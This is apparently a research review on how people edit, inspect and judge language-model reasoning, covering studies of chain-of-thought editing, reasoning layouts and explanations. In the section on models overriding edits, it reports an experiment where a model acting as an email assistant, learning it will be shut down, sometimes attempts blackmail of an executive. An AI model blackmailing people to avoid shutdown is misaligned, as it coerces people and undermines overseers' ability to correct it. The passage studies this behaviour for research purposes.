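When the user points at a sentence in the answer, Hippo also highlights the related parts of the tree. GPT-4o makes these links by comparing meanings, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the links do not indicate a causal relationship inside the model, so the highlighting doesn't show where the sentence came from. The user would have to change a step to find out whether it affected the answer.

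### Who corrected the answer?

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) did measure accuracy. The system shows a chain of thought as a graph. Users can flag a doubtful step, delete a step and everything that follows from it, or add a new step for the model to continue from. The study used Llama-2-70B. Its 24 participants, all from a university, had backgrounds in computer science or related fields and made an average of 2.1 changes per task.

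| Task | Accuracy with an ordinary chain of thought | Accuracy with Vis-CoT | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 74.8% | 91.7% | 67% |
| Yes-or-no questions with several steps (StrategyQA) | 79.5% | 94.1% | 71% |
| Planning, such as conference schedules | 68.0% | 92.0% | 75% |

The last column shows the gain in accuracy divided by the original error rate. These are large improvements, but an example from the paper suggests that most of the gain may come from the person. A farmer has 15 cows and 23 chickens, sells 6 cows and buys 8 more chickens. The question is how many legs are now on the farm. The model correctly worked out that 9 cows have 36 legs and 31 chickens have 62, for a total of 98. It then added two legs for the farmer and answered 100.

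The participant pruned the step about the farmer, which left 98 as the answer, and stopped there. The model had already done the arithmetic and did no further reasoning after the edit. Someone reading the same steps as plain text could also have decided to leave out the farmer and written down 98.

People in the comparison group could only accept the model's solution or ask for a new one, so the study can't separate the benefit of the graph from the benefit of being able to make corrections at all. The study also lacked a group who solved the problems alone. University students with computing backgrounds can do most school arithmetic and might have scored 91.7 percent without a model.

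*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test by comparing edits to the reasoning with corrections typed into a chat. The model answered 54.15 percent of 20,000 difficult maths and science questions correctly before any correction. One round of correction raised this to 65.18 percent by chat and 74.89 percent by editing. Editing therefore added roughly 21 points and chat 11, a difference of just under 10 points.

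Editing accounts for only part of those 10 points. Before the model tries again, the system removes most of the text after the edit, hides numbers in the remaining text, and has another model condense the result. Without the condensing, performance fell noticeably on a different set of questions. The advantage of editing also depended on the model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 41.8 percent after one round of editing and 40.6 percent after one round of chat.

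Most of the corrections came from a language model with access to the reference solution, not from people. The main results therefore show how well a model responds to corrections based on a known solution. The researchers compared this substitute with students from highly ranked universities on 200 of the hardest problems that the model being tested had got wrong. Within four rounds, the students guided that model to a correct solution on 172 problems, and the substitute did so on 150.

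Some of the improvement may not need outside correction. In another comparison, the model started at 81.6 percent accuracy and reached 88.7 percent after one round of criticising its own work, compared with 91.8 percent after one round of outside edits. Self-criticism therefore achieved about 70 percent of the gain from outside edits. By the fifth round, the figures were 90.6 and 96.8 percent, and self-criticism achieved about 59 percent of the gain. Outside corrections appear to matter more for the errors that remain after the easy ones are fixed.

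### What an edit can reveal

A user can also learn something about how the model reached its answer by editing the steps. If she changes a step and the result changes, she has run her own intervention test and learned that the result depends on that step.

Suppose she replaces "use more graphics" with "bring a handout", and the paragraph for Alex then recommends a handout. She knows that the paragraph draws on the list of suggestions, but she still doesn't know why the model suggested graphics. She could go back a step, change the problem from "too much text" to "text too small", and see whether the model still suggests graphics. If it doesn't, the suggestion depends on how the problem is worded. She can trace the answer back through earlier calls this way, but she can't trace what happens within a single call.

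Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues used comparisons of this kind to learn from the model's behaviour, without relying on its explanations of that behaviour. One person making flashcards noticed that the model produced more useful sentences when the topic was "accommodation" than when it was "topics related to public transportation", which suggested that short keywords worked better. Five people who added an extra rewriting step in different places found that the model was better at rewriting sentences than whole paragraphs.

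An edit can also mislead, because a model may give different answers to the same input. Suppose a model recommends confronting the friend in 60 percent of runs, however the user edits a particular step. If she runs it once before editing that step and once after, the two recommendations will differ 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). She may well conclude that the step was decisive when it had no effect.

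To avoid this mistake, she needs to run both versions several times. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is not enough to establish what caused an answer. They generated 100 continuations from each sentence of the traces they studied most closely. Wu and colleagues compare repeat runs with nothing changed to rolling the dice again in the hope of better output. Most participants were probably rerunning for that reason, but someone who wants to know what a step does needs some unchanged runs for comparison.

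### When the model overrides an edit

An edit is more likely to have its intended effect in a chain of separate calls, because the software controls what each call receives. Suppose the user deletes the problem about engaging the audience, along with its suggestions, just before the final step. That step doesn't receive the original feedback, so the model could bring the problem back only by guessing. In a continuous trace, the feedback is still in the prompt, so the model can restore what she removed. Even with separate calls, the final paragraph may leave out a suggestion she adds.

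Macar and colleagues studied edits to continuous traces in a scenario where a model acts as an email assistant. The model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it sometimes tries to blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as one asking whether it was really the right approach. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from what the model produced when they had it continue repeatedly from the same point.

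Handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan 65 percent of the time, almost as often as the model's own sentences (67 percent). But handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the model went on to attempt blackmail, while its own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases prevented blackmail entirely. So a user who edits a step and sees the next few lines change may wrongly think she has changed the model's decision too.

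Ideas the researchers removed also tended to return later in the trace. Sentences about the model's own survival usually disappeared for good after one to four attempts, but plans were harder to remove. Someone who deletes a plan therefore needs to check that the model hasn't written it again in different words.

Handwritten edits seem more likely to influence a model in mathematics. The model continued as if the text were unchanged after 9 percent of handwritten insertions in maths problems, compared with 25 percent in the blackmail scenario. But Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that a model could still repeat the same faulty steps when the edited reasoning closely resembled the original, so their system rewrites much of the text around an edit.

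Detection of the tampering is unlikely to explain why models override most edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that recent reasoning models could detect such changes with only very modest accuracy and struggled to identify what had changed. A model can return to its earlier conclusion simply because the prompt still leads to it.

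A model that overrides a user's mistaken edit protects her from her own error. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may instead follow the wrong correction and produce reasons to support it. The edited trace then contains the user's error, along with reasons that may make her more confident in it.

### The costs of editing

Nine of the 20 people who used AI Chains found the chains more complex than the text box and harder to learn, although they also found them transparent and educational. Four had trouble seeing how a particular change would affect the final result, and said the effects of their actions were more direct in the text box. This is a serious drawback for a tool meant to show how the parts of a task fit together. Wu and colleagues suggest participants may have had this trouble because they started with chains designed by someone else, and most people worked more fluently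 once they had modified them.

Three people preferred the text box for trying out ideas freely. One suggested exploring in the text box first and moving to a chain once the goal was clear. But five of the 20 wandered off the task when using the text box. One of them became so curious about a suspicious man in a practice sentence that they started having the model write a story about him.

Dividing a task can also make the result worse. If Alex doesn't engage his audience and speaks too quietly, the two problems may have a common remedy, but separate calls to the model would address each one alone. Wu and colleagues add that a ready-made chain may make a system less transparent if it divides the task in a way the user wouldn't. When parts are easier to edit in isolation, the user also has to do more to keep track of how they relate to each other.

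Editing can save time. People using Vis-CoT spent an average of 285 seconds on a task, compared with 411 for those who had to regenerate whole solutions, but the Vis-CoT users were slower on problems the model had solved correctly the first time. With Hippo, some participants wanted to skip the reasoning and read the answer, and one felt that a model that asked for confirmation so often couldn't be very good. Nine of the 16 Hippo participants had said beforehand that they rarely looked at a model's reasoning in ordinary use, and two said they never did.

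A person who reads every step still has to notice something worth changing. One of Hippo's users didn't edit the reasoning because it "made a lot of sense", but a mistaken step can make sense to a reader as easily as a correct one.

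## Does a better layout of the reasoning help people find errors?

People can correct a faulty step only if they notice it. Rather than having people edit the reasoning, some researchers have therefore tried to make errors easier to see. They present the reasoning as separate steps, code or a diagram, without changing the model's answer.

### Four ways to lay out a solution

Zhou and colleagues, who supplied the problem about the bathroom floor, ran the most direct test. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and excluded four who averaged under 20 or over 400 seconds per question. Each of the other 125 reviewed ten solutions to school maths problems, all in one randomly assigned format.

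Take the faulty solution that divides 7,200 square inches by 12 and gets 600 square feet. In plain text, the division is one sentence in a series of paragraphs. In stepped text, the reader sees it on its own and clicks a button to move on. In pseudo-code, which resembles a computer program, it would be a line such as "area_feet = area_inches / 12", and a panel tracks the values. In the graph, an arrow runs from a box containing 7,200 to a box containing 600.

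The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which of its four to seven steps was wrong.

| Format | Correct-or-incorrect judgement was right | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

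All three alternatives did significantly better than plain text on both judgement accuracy and step-finding, though the results for stepped text were only just significant. The three didn't differ significantly from each other in judgement accuracy, so the study doesn't establish that a graph is better than stepped text. It also doesn't establish that any format saves time, because no two formats differed significantly in speed.

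Some of the printed statistics must be wrong. The paper gives the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judgements, step-finding and time. Three different outcomes would almost never agree to two decimal places. The result is especially implausible for time, where the averages differ by at most 7 seconds and the standard deviations are around 40. One comparison of step-finding also has a U statistic of 300.8, but U must be a multiple of 0.5 because it counts the pairs of people, one from each group, in which the first did better, with half a point for a tie. These look like copying mistakes, and the gap between the graph and plain text is probably large enough to remain after they are corrected.

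### When nine solutions in ten are wrong

Only one solution in ten was free of errors, so a student could score 90 percent by rejecting every solution, which is higher than any of the four groups scored. Zhou and colleagues chose this split because they wanted to include all nine of their error types and thought that the 18 questions needed for an even split would tire people out.

Let r be the share of solutions that are right, A the share of right solutions that people accept, and B the share of wrong solutions that they reject. Then:

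accuracy = r × A + (1 − r) × B

Here r is 0.1. The graph group scored 85.6 percent, so its B must lie between 84.0 percent (if everyone accepted the sound solution) and 95.1 percent (if nobody did). For plain text, B must lie between 70.6 and 81.7 percent. These ranges don't overlap, so the graph group must have rejected more of the faulty solutions. It may also have rejected more of the sound ones, but we can't tell from the overall score. With about 31 people per format and one sound solution each, any estimate of false alarms would be rough.

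This problem mostly doesn't affect step-finding, because a random guess at the faulty step would be right only 14 to 25 percent of the time. The rise from 66.1 to 85.2 percent is therefore the study's best evidence that layout helps people find errors. It can't show whether layout helps people accept sound reasoning, because a sound solution has no faulty step to find.

The mix of right and wrong answers matters because a display can help people judge one kind and hinder them with the other. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested coloured highlights that link facts in a model's answer to the same facts in the question. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, drawn from a pool that was half right and half wrong, with at most two minutes per answer. Some students saw only highlighted answers, and the others saw the same text without highlights.

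The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. Students who saw them accepted more of the right answers (84.5 percent, compared with 78.8 percent for students who didn't) but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (54.8 percent, compared with 72.2 percent). The table applies the formula to these rates.

| Share of answers that are right | Accuracy without highlights | Accuracy with highlights |
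|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 57.8% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% |

Highlights help overall only when more than about 75 percent of the answers are right. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is usually the case, since models are right more often than wrong. But the threshold holds only if people would behave the same way with a different mix of right and wrong answers, and if accepting a wrong answer is no worse than rejecting a right one. Someone whose job is to catch the occasional mistake would probably do better without the highlights.

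### Which part of the layout helped?

Zhou and colleagues' three alternatives to plain text differed from it in more than the arrangement of the steps. They also had a separate panel with the problem and a summary of its key quantities, and they gave each variable its own colour.

Stepped text, which has no diagram, raised judgement accuracy by 7.1 points, compared with 12.1 for the graph, and step-finding by 13.2 points, compared with 19.1. The summary, the colours or the division into steps may therefore have produced most of the graph's gains. The colours are the least likely cause, because Zhou and colleagues based them on the highlights in *HoT*, which would have lowered accuracy by 15 points if nine in ten answers had been wrong.

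A newer study seems at first to contradict the idea that structure helps. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in six styles, planted errors in some of the solutions and showed the solutions to 50 people. The table gives results for the four styles that differ most clearly in structure.

| Style | Faulty step found | False alarms on sound solutions | Chosen as overall favourite |
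|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Sub-questions, solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A plan, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A reusable template, then the solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People did best with the ordinary chain of thought. They most often said that sub-questions made errors easiest to locate, but they also raised the most false alarms with that style.

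These percentages come from small samples. Each person judged each style once in this task, so each row covers at most 50 judgements, split between sound and faulty solutions. False-alarm rates of 7.7 and 19.2 percent would be consistent with two and five mistakes in 26 judgements. The gaps in step-finding are harder to explain by chance, but each person saw the same problem solved in all six styles and may have spotted some errors by comparing the solutions.

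The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dividing a solution into steps may well help readers find errors even if adding further structure does not. Lim and colleagues displayed every style as a list of separate steps, so their ordinary chain of thought was closer to stepped text than to plain text. GPT-5 also wrote a new solution for each style, so the styles differ in wording and length. A plan or a template gives the reader more to check, and may distract from the step that contains the error.

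### What an arrow in the graph means

Zhou and colleagues took the faulty solutions from an existing collection whose creators had planted and labelled the errors. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet tag the facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables in each solution. A language model then combined the tagged text with a template to produce the display.

An arrow from 7,200 to 600 means that the written solution gets 600 from 7,200. It doesn't record any model's internal calculation. If a model had copied 50 from a stray note and written sound arithmetic to match, the graph would show the arithmetic but not the note. The study therefore measures only verifiability.

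It also tested people who already had the knowledge they needed. All had taken a maths course beyond high school, and the problems were meant for younger pupils.

### Longer reasoning traces

A seven-step solution is short enough to read in full, but a reasoning trace may have over a hundred steps. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide traces by DeepSeek-R1 into four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. One display shows the phases as blocks that open to show summaries and then the original text. The other places the phases along a timeline. Eighteen people used both displays and the raw text, with a different problem for each format.

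Participants described the model's strategy somewhat better with the displays, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for the raw text. The blocks reduced their perceived workload from 20.5 to 12.5 on a 100-point scale. All but one participant preferred a display to the raw text, which one person compared to "a book without chapters". The displays didn't save a detectable amount of time.

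People improved most at estimating how much of the trace consisted of checking, with the median error falling from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3. But both displays show this share directly, so people only had to read it off, and the share depends on which steps Gemini classed as checking. It was harder to tell when the model had become confident in its answer. Thirteen of the 18 people identified the right step with the blocks, 11 with the raw text and 8 with the timeline.

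The displays didn't help people judge whether the answer was right. Seventeen of the 18 judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were so easy that they left almost no room for improvement. In one, Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and a reader can work out the total of 72 without reading a trace. The study therefore can't show whether such a display would help people judge an answer they couldn't work out for themselves.

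Felder and colleagues don't claim that a trace accurately describes the model's underlying process, but a user could easily read too much into the timeline, which gives each phase space in proportion to its number of steps. In one trace, 88 percent of the steps were checking or refinement. One participant noticed that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. A long stretch of checking on the timeline means that the model wrote many checking steps, which may have had no effect on the answer.

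In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) also used software to look for errors. Their system, ReasonDiag, splits a trace into sentences, searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic solver to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. It marks suspected errors in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. One maths student followed a red line back through a 97-step trace to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

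Most of ReasonDiag's red marks are false alarms. On 13 hand-labelled traces, it caught about 80 percent of the errors on average, but only about 31 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. This is partly deliberate. The system flags a factual claim if its sources conflict or it finds none, and flags a conclusion if the solver detects even a small gap in the logic. Chen and colleagues argue that a missed error is worse than a false alarm, which only gives the user another sentence to check. That is reasonable if the user does check, but a user who takes the red marks at face value will reject a lot of sound reasoning.

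Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. These are the participants' own ratings, and no group read plain text for comparison. Some people struggled with the diagram when one step affected many others, and one said "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

### Linking claims to their sources

Checking a summary of a scientific paper usually means going back to the paper. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits both a model's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. The user can see which claims in the answer have support, which don't, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out. The researchers compared the system with an interface that linked sentences to source passages, as many commercial tools do.

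Twenty-six NASA researchers used each interface once. Each time, they edited a draft of about 300 words that a model had written about papers on Mars exploration. Their average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary source links and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). But their measured reliance on the draft was 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The measure was:

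reliance = 1 − (number of word changes ÷ number of words in the longer version)

A reliance score of 1 means the person changed nothing. The formula ignores common words such as "the" and counts every other word equally. Suppose a draft has 200 counted words and its only error is a crew size of 50 that should be 36. A researcher who finds and corrects the error scores 0.995, almost the same as someone who never looked. A researcher who rewrites every sentence for style but misses the error scores much lower.

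The result therefore doesn't show that people ignored the information PaperTrail gave them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that some may have left the text unchanged because they expected the system to warn them of problems. Nobody assessed whether the edited drafts were more accurate, so the study also can't show whether the loss of trust was justified.

The study conditions also discouraged careful checking. The instructions suggested 20 minutes per task, and the answer to a new question took about 90 seconds to arrive. More than half of the participants complained of too little time, and one said the lack of time had made them depend on the AI more. Participants also rated PaperTrail less usable than the simpler interface (4.48 versus 5.05). The researchers excluded data from another 12 people who finished the study, in some cases because slow responses had kept them from engaging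 with the information.

People who trusted the model more also changed less of its draft when they had ordinary links (a correlation of 0.57), but this correlation was only 0.06 with PaperTrail. Perhaps PaperTrail users were responding to the evidence for particular claims instead of their general opinion of the model. With 26 people working in a hurry, the difference could also be noise.

PaperTrail's links have the same limit as the arrows in the graph. The system creates them after the model has written its answer, so a match shows that a paper supports a claim but not that the model got the claim from that paper. A missing match is also ambiguous, because the system may have failed to extract the relevant claim from the paper. In tests on two other collections of scientific text, its extraction method recovered 62 and 88 percent of the claims on the reference lists.

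### Which reasoning suits these displays?

These displays are most promising when the reader can check each step separately, as with a calculation, a unit conversion or a crew size reported in a paper. Even on suitable problems, much of a trace can't be checked. Of the 2,030 sentences in the 13 traces that Chen and colleagues used, 1,171 made a checkable claim. The others included remarks such as "Let us consider this approach".

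These displays are less suitable when the quality of an answer depends on how its parts fit together. A literature review can cite a source for every claim and still mislead by giving a weak study as much space as a strong one. PaperTrail can show that the review left out a claim, but a researcher has to decide whether the omission matters. For a personal dilemma, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food, a diagram can set out the assumptions without showing which choice is right.

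The reader's knowledge also limits how much a better layout can help. Putting a cross product in its own coloured box will not help someone check it if they have never heard of cross products.

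## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

People often ask language models questions they can't answer themselves, and then the explanation may be all they have to judge the answer by. For example, someone who has never heard of cross products may have to decide whether to accept an answer that depends on one.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Less over-reliance isn't always an improvement. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which measures such as making people wait before reading the AI's explanation led them to accept fewer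 wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones.

### Scoring people's judgement

Telling better judgement apart from greater suspicion takes two numbers. Let A be the share of right answers that people accept, and let W be the share of wrong answers that they accept. A simple index of discrimination is the difference:

discrimination = A − W

Someone who accepts every answer, or rejects every answer, scores 0. Someone who accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones scores 100.

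Palod and colleagues also use a measure they call false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If r is the share of all the answers that are right, then:

false trust = (1 − r) × W ÷ (r × A + (1 − r) × W)

Suppose a person judges four right answers and four wrong ones, and accepts three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. She accepts 75 percent of the right answers and 50 percent of the wrong ones, so her discrimination is 25 points. Two of the five answers she accepts are wrong, so her false trust is 40 percent.

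False trust matters to anyone who acts on the answers they accept, but it depends heavily on how often the model is right. If the same person judged a model that was right 90 percent of the time, and accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, her false trust would fall to about 7 percent. False trust also ignores the right answers that people reject, so someone who accepted only one answer would have no false trust if that answer was right.

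### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues showed participants eight problems with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of them wrong, and paid a 25-cent bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. The participants knew some science but too little to confirm the answers. The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw one type of explanation: R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3's case for the answer, or V3's cases both for and against it. The summary was meant to resemble what commercial products display.

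| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Answer and the case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
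| Answer and the cases for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because people shown the trace did almost exactly as well. They also write that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, but the summary group did both too.

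The paper says that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust", but in its results, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. A footnote suggests that these people knew too little to judge an answer on its own. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations helped the other groups.

The two-sided explanations may still suit someone who would rather reject a right answer than accept a wrong one. People who read them accepted 46.9 percent of the wrong answers, the lowest share of any group. People who read the trace did about as well overall because they accepted more of the right answers.

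These differences are uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for these results. If we treat every judgement as independent, each discrimination score has a standard error of about 7 points. A gap as large as the one between the answer-only group and either of the best groups would then arise by chance about one time in seven. The study doesn't establish whether any of the explanations improved discrimination, or which one is best.

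The results also varied with whether people thought they could solve the problem. When they said they couldn't, they did best with the trace, judging 58.9 percent of answers correctly, compared with 46.7 percent with the answer alone. When they thought they might solve it given more time, they did best with the two-sided explanations, at 64.0 percent. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80.0 percent correctly with the answer alone but only 61.5 percent with the two-sided explanations. These subgroups are even smaller, so the differences may be noise.

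One of the paper's examples suggests how arguments against a right answer could mislead someone who already knows it. R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly, and V3's case against the answer mostly listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of a half. A careful reader might notice that V3 had found no actual mistake and become more confident in the answer, but a less careful one might just see a list of objections.

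### When people call an explanation helpful

People rated V3's argument for the answer as a better account of how the AI reached it than R1's own trace, even though V3 had no part in producing the answer. This is the clearest sign in these studies that an answer can seem explained when it isn't.

The ratings were also a poor guide to whether people had judged the answers correctly. When people called the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. People rated the trace after deciding whether the answer was right, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

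People make a similar mistake about ordinary chatbot replies. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 16 people to think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its replies explained, somewhat faithfully, how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because the reply was in steps, and two because it cited sources. Three participants, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly disagreed. One said ChatGPT was just "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

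### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues then ran a larger, preregistered experiment (they published their plan beforehand). They asked 308 US adults factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw replies from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The researchers counted Theta's answer as accepted if the participant's final answer matched it.

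| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discrimination was negative in two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore tended to match people's hunches. The differences between the rows are better evidence about explanations than the scores themselves.

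Without links, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the explanation may simply have made people more willing to agree. Without an explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, a statistically significant difference. When links were already there, adding an explanation did not further help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

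Participants also rated how well Theta had justified its answer. When they saw an explanation and no links, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so readers could not have used how good the justification seemed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The links were all real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate information, unlike some chatbots' sources. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for people who ignored the links. Some of this difference may be because more careful people chose to open them. Most of the people who opened a link when Theta was wrong still gave the wrong answer.

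An explanation can also reveal an error by contradicting itself. One of Theta's replies stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People accepted 69.7 percent of these answers, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions were unplanned and affected only three questions, so other differences between the questions could account for part of the gap.

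People can notice a contradiction without outside knowledge, yet about seven in ten still gave the same wrong answer as Theta. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions. This seems worth trying, though it might make people more likely to trust a wrong answer whose explanation is consistent.

### Missing steps and confident wording

Readers find it harder to notice that something is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a situation, made up of a picture and some text, and one AI judgement about whether it was morally acceptable. Each judgement came with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers started with sound reasoning written by GPT-4V, left some of it unchanged, and altered the rest by either removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

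| Reasoning | People who said it contained an error | Difference from sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 23.9 points |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 points |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50.8 points |

The last column measures how well people told sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, rather than right answers from wrong ones. People did less than half as well with missing steps as with contradictions. Carelessness doesn't explain all of this gap, because a reader may reasonably think a missing step is too obvious to mention. Missing steps may also be the most common of the three flaws in practice. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 assess reasoning by six models that work with images, and it found omissions in roughly 56 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the model.

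People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who read sound reasoning, averaging 4.08 out of 7 compared with 4.21. Those who reported the flaw averaged 3.30. Park and colleagues rightly caution that this doesn't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people less attentive.

They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" for a hedged version and "definitely" for a confident one. An error was reported by 50.4 percent of people with hedged wording, 47.0 percent with neutral wording and 40.5 percent with confident wording. Agreement and trust barely changed.

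Park and colleagues interpret this as a sign that confident wording made people check the reasoning less carefully. However, the percentages for tone appear to include people who read sound reasoning, since the average for the three flaws alone would be about 58 percent. Part of the fall could therefore come from fewer people wrongly reporting flaws in sound reasoning, which would be an improvement. Still, the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording did hide some real flaws.

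If a confident tone hides errors, it might help to make a model sound uncertain when it is more likely to be wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* by rewriting a model's least confident answers in more hedged language. This barely helped the language models that judged the answers in place of human readers, because the answering model's confidence was often a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

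### When checking costs less than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple account of these mixed results. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that its faithfulness is largely irrelevant for this purpose. In the paper's maze example, a person has to solve the maze to check an AI's claim that a route to the exit exists. If the AI also draws the route, she only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

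Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in the five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced this result. The pair did outperform both in three of those tasks, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the results of the studies were already available at the time.

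Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar idea. In the first of their five experiments, 340 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The route made no detectable difference in the 10-by-10 and 25-by-25 mazes. This makes sense for the smallest mazes, which people could solve about as easily as they could check a route. But the researchers had expected the route to help in the medium mazes too, so their theory was only partly right about how hard a problem has to be before an explanation helps.

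Their later experiments varied how hard the explanations were to check and how much people were paid for correct answers. Directions written out as "left, up, right" are harder to check than a highlighted route, because the reader has to trace them onto the maze. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. It also fell when the pay was higher, so over-reliance is at least partly a choice about how much effort to make.

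A little arithmetic makes the choice clearer. Let q be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and v the cost of checking the explanation. Let d be the share of wrong answers that the check would catch. Checking is better than accepting the answer straight away if:

v < d × q × L

Suppose an answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste an hour. A check that catches every error is then worth up to six minutes of the user's time (0.1 × 60), and one that catches half of them is worth up to three. If she could solve the problem herself in two minutes, she should probably do that instead.

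Explanations were unusually likely to help with the mazes, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A language model can justify a wrong answer without making a mistake the reader can see. For many people in the study by Palod and colleagues, d was probably close to zero however long they looked.

Explanations may also add little for people who can already judge most answers without help. Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths test and asked them to judge answers to competition-style problems. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9 percent when they also saw the reasoning. The difference is small enough to be chance.

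To study more answers than the students could, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as judges. They divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a judge could tell this without the reasoning. They averaged the judges' accuracy across the groups, giving each group equal weight, so a judge that accepts everything scores only 50 percent even if nearly all the answers are right.

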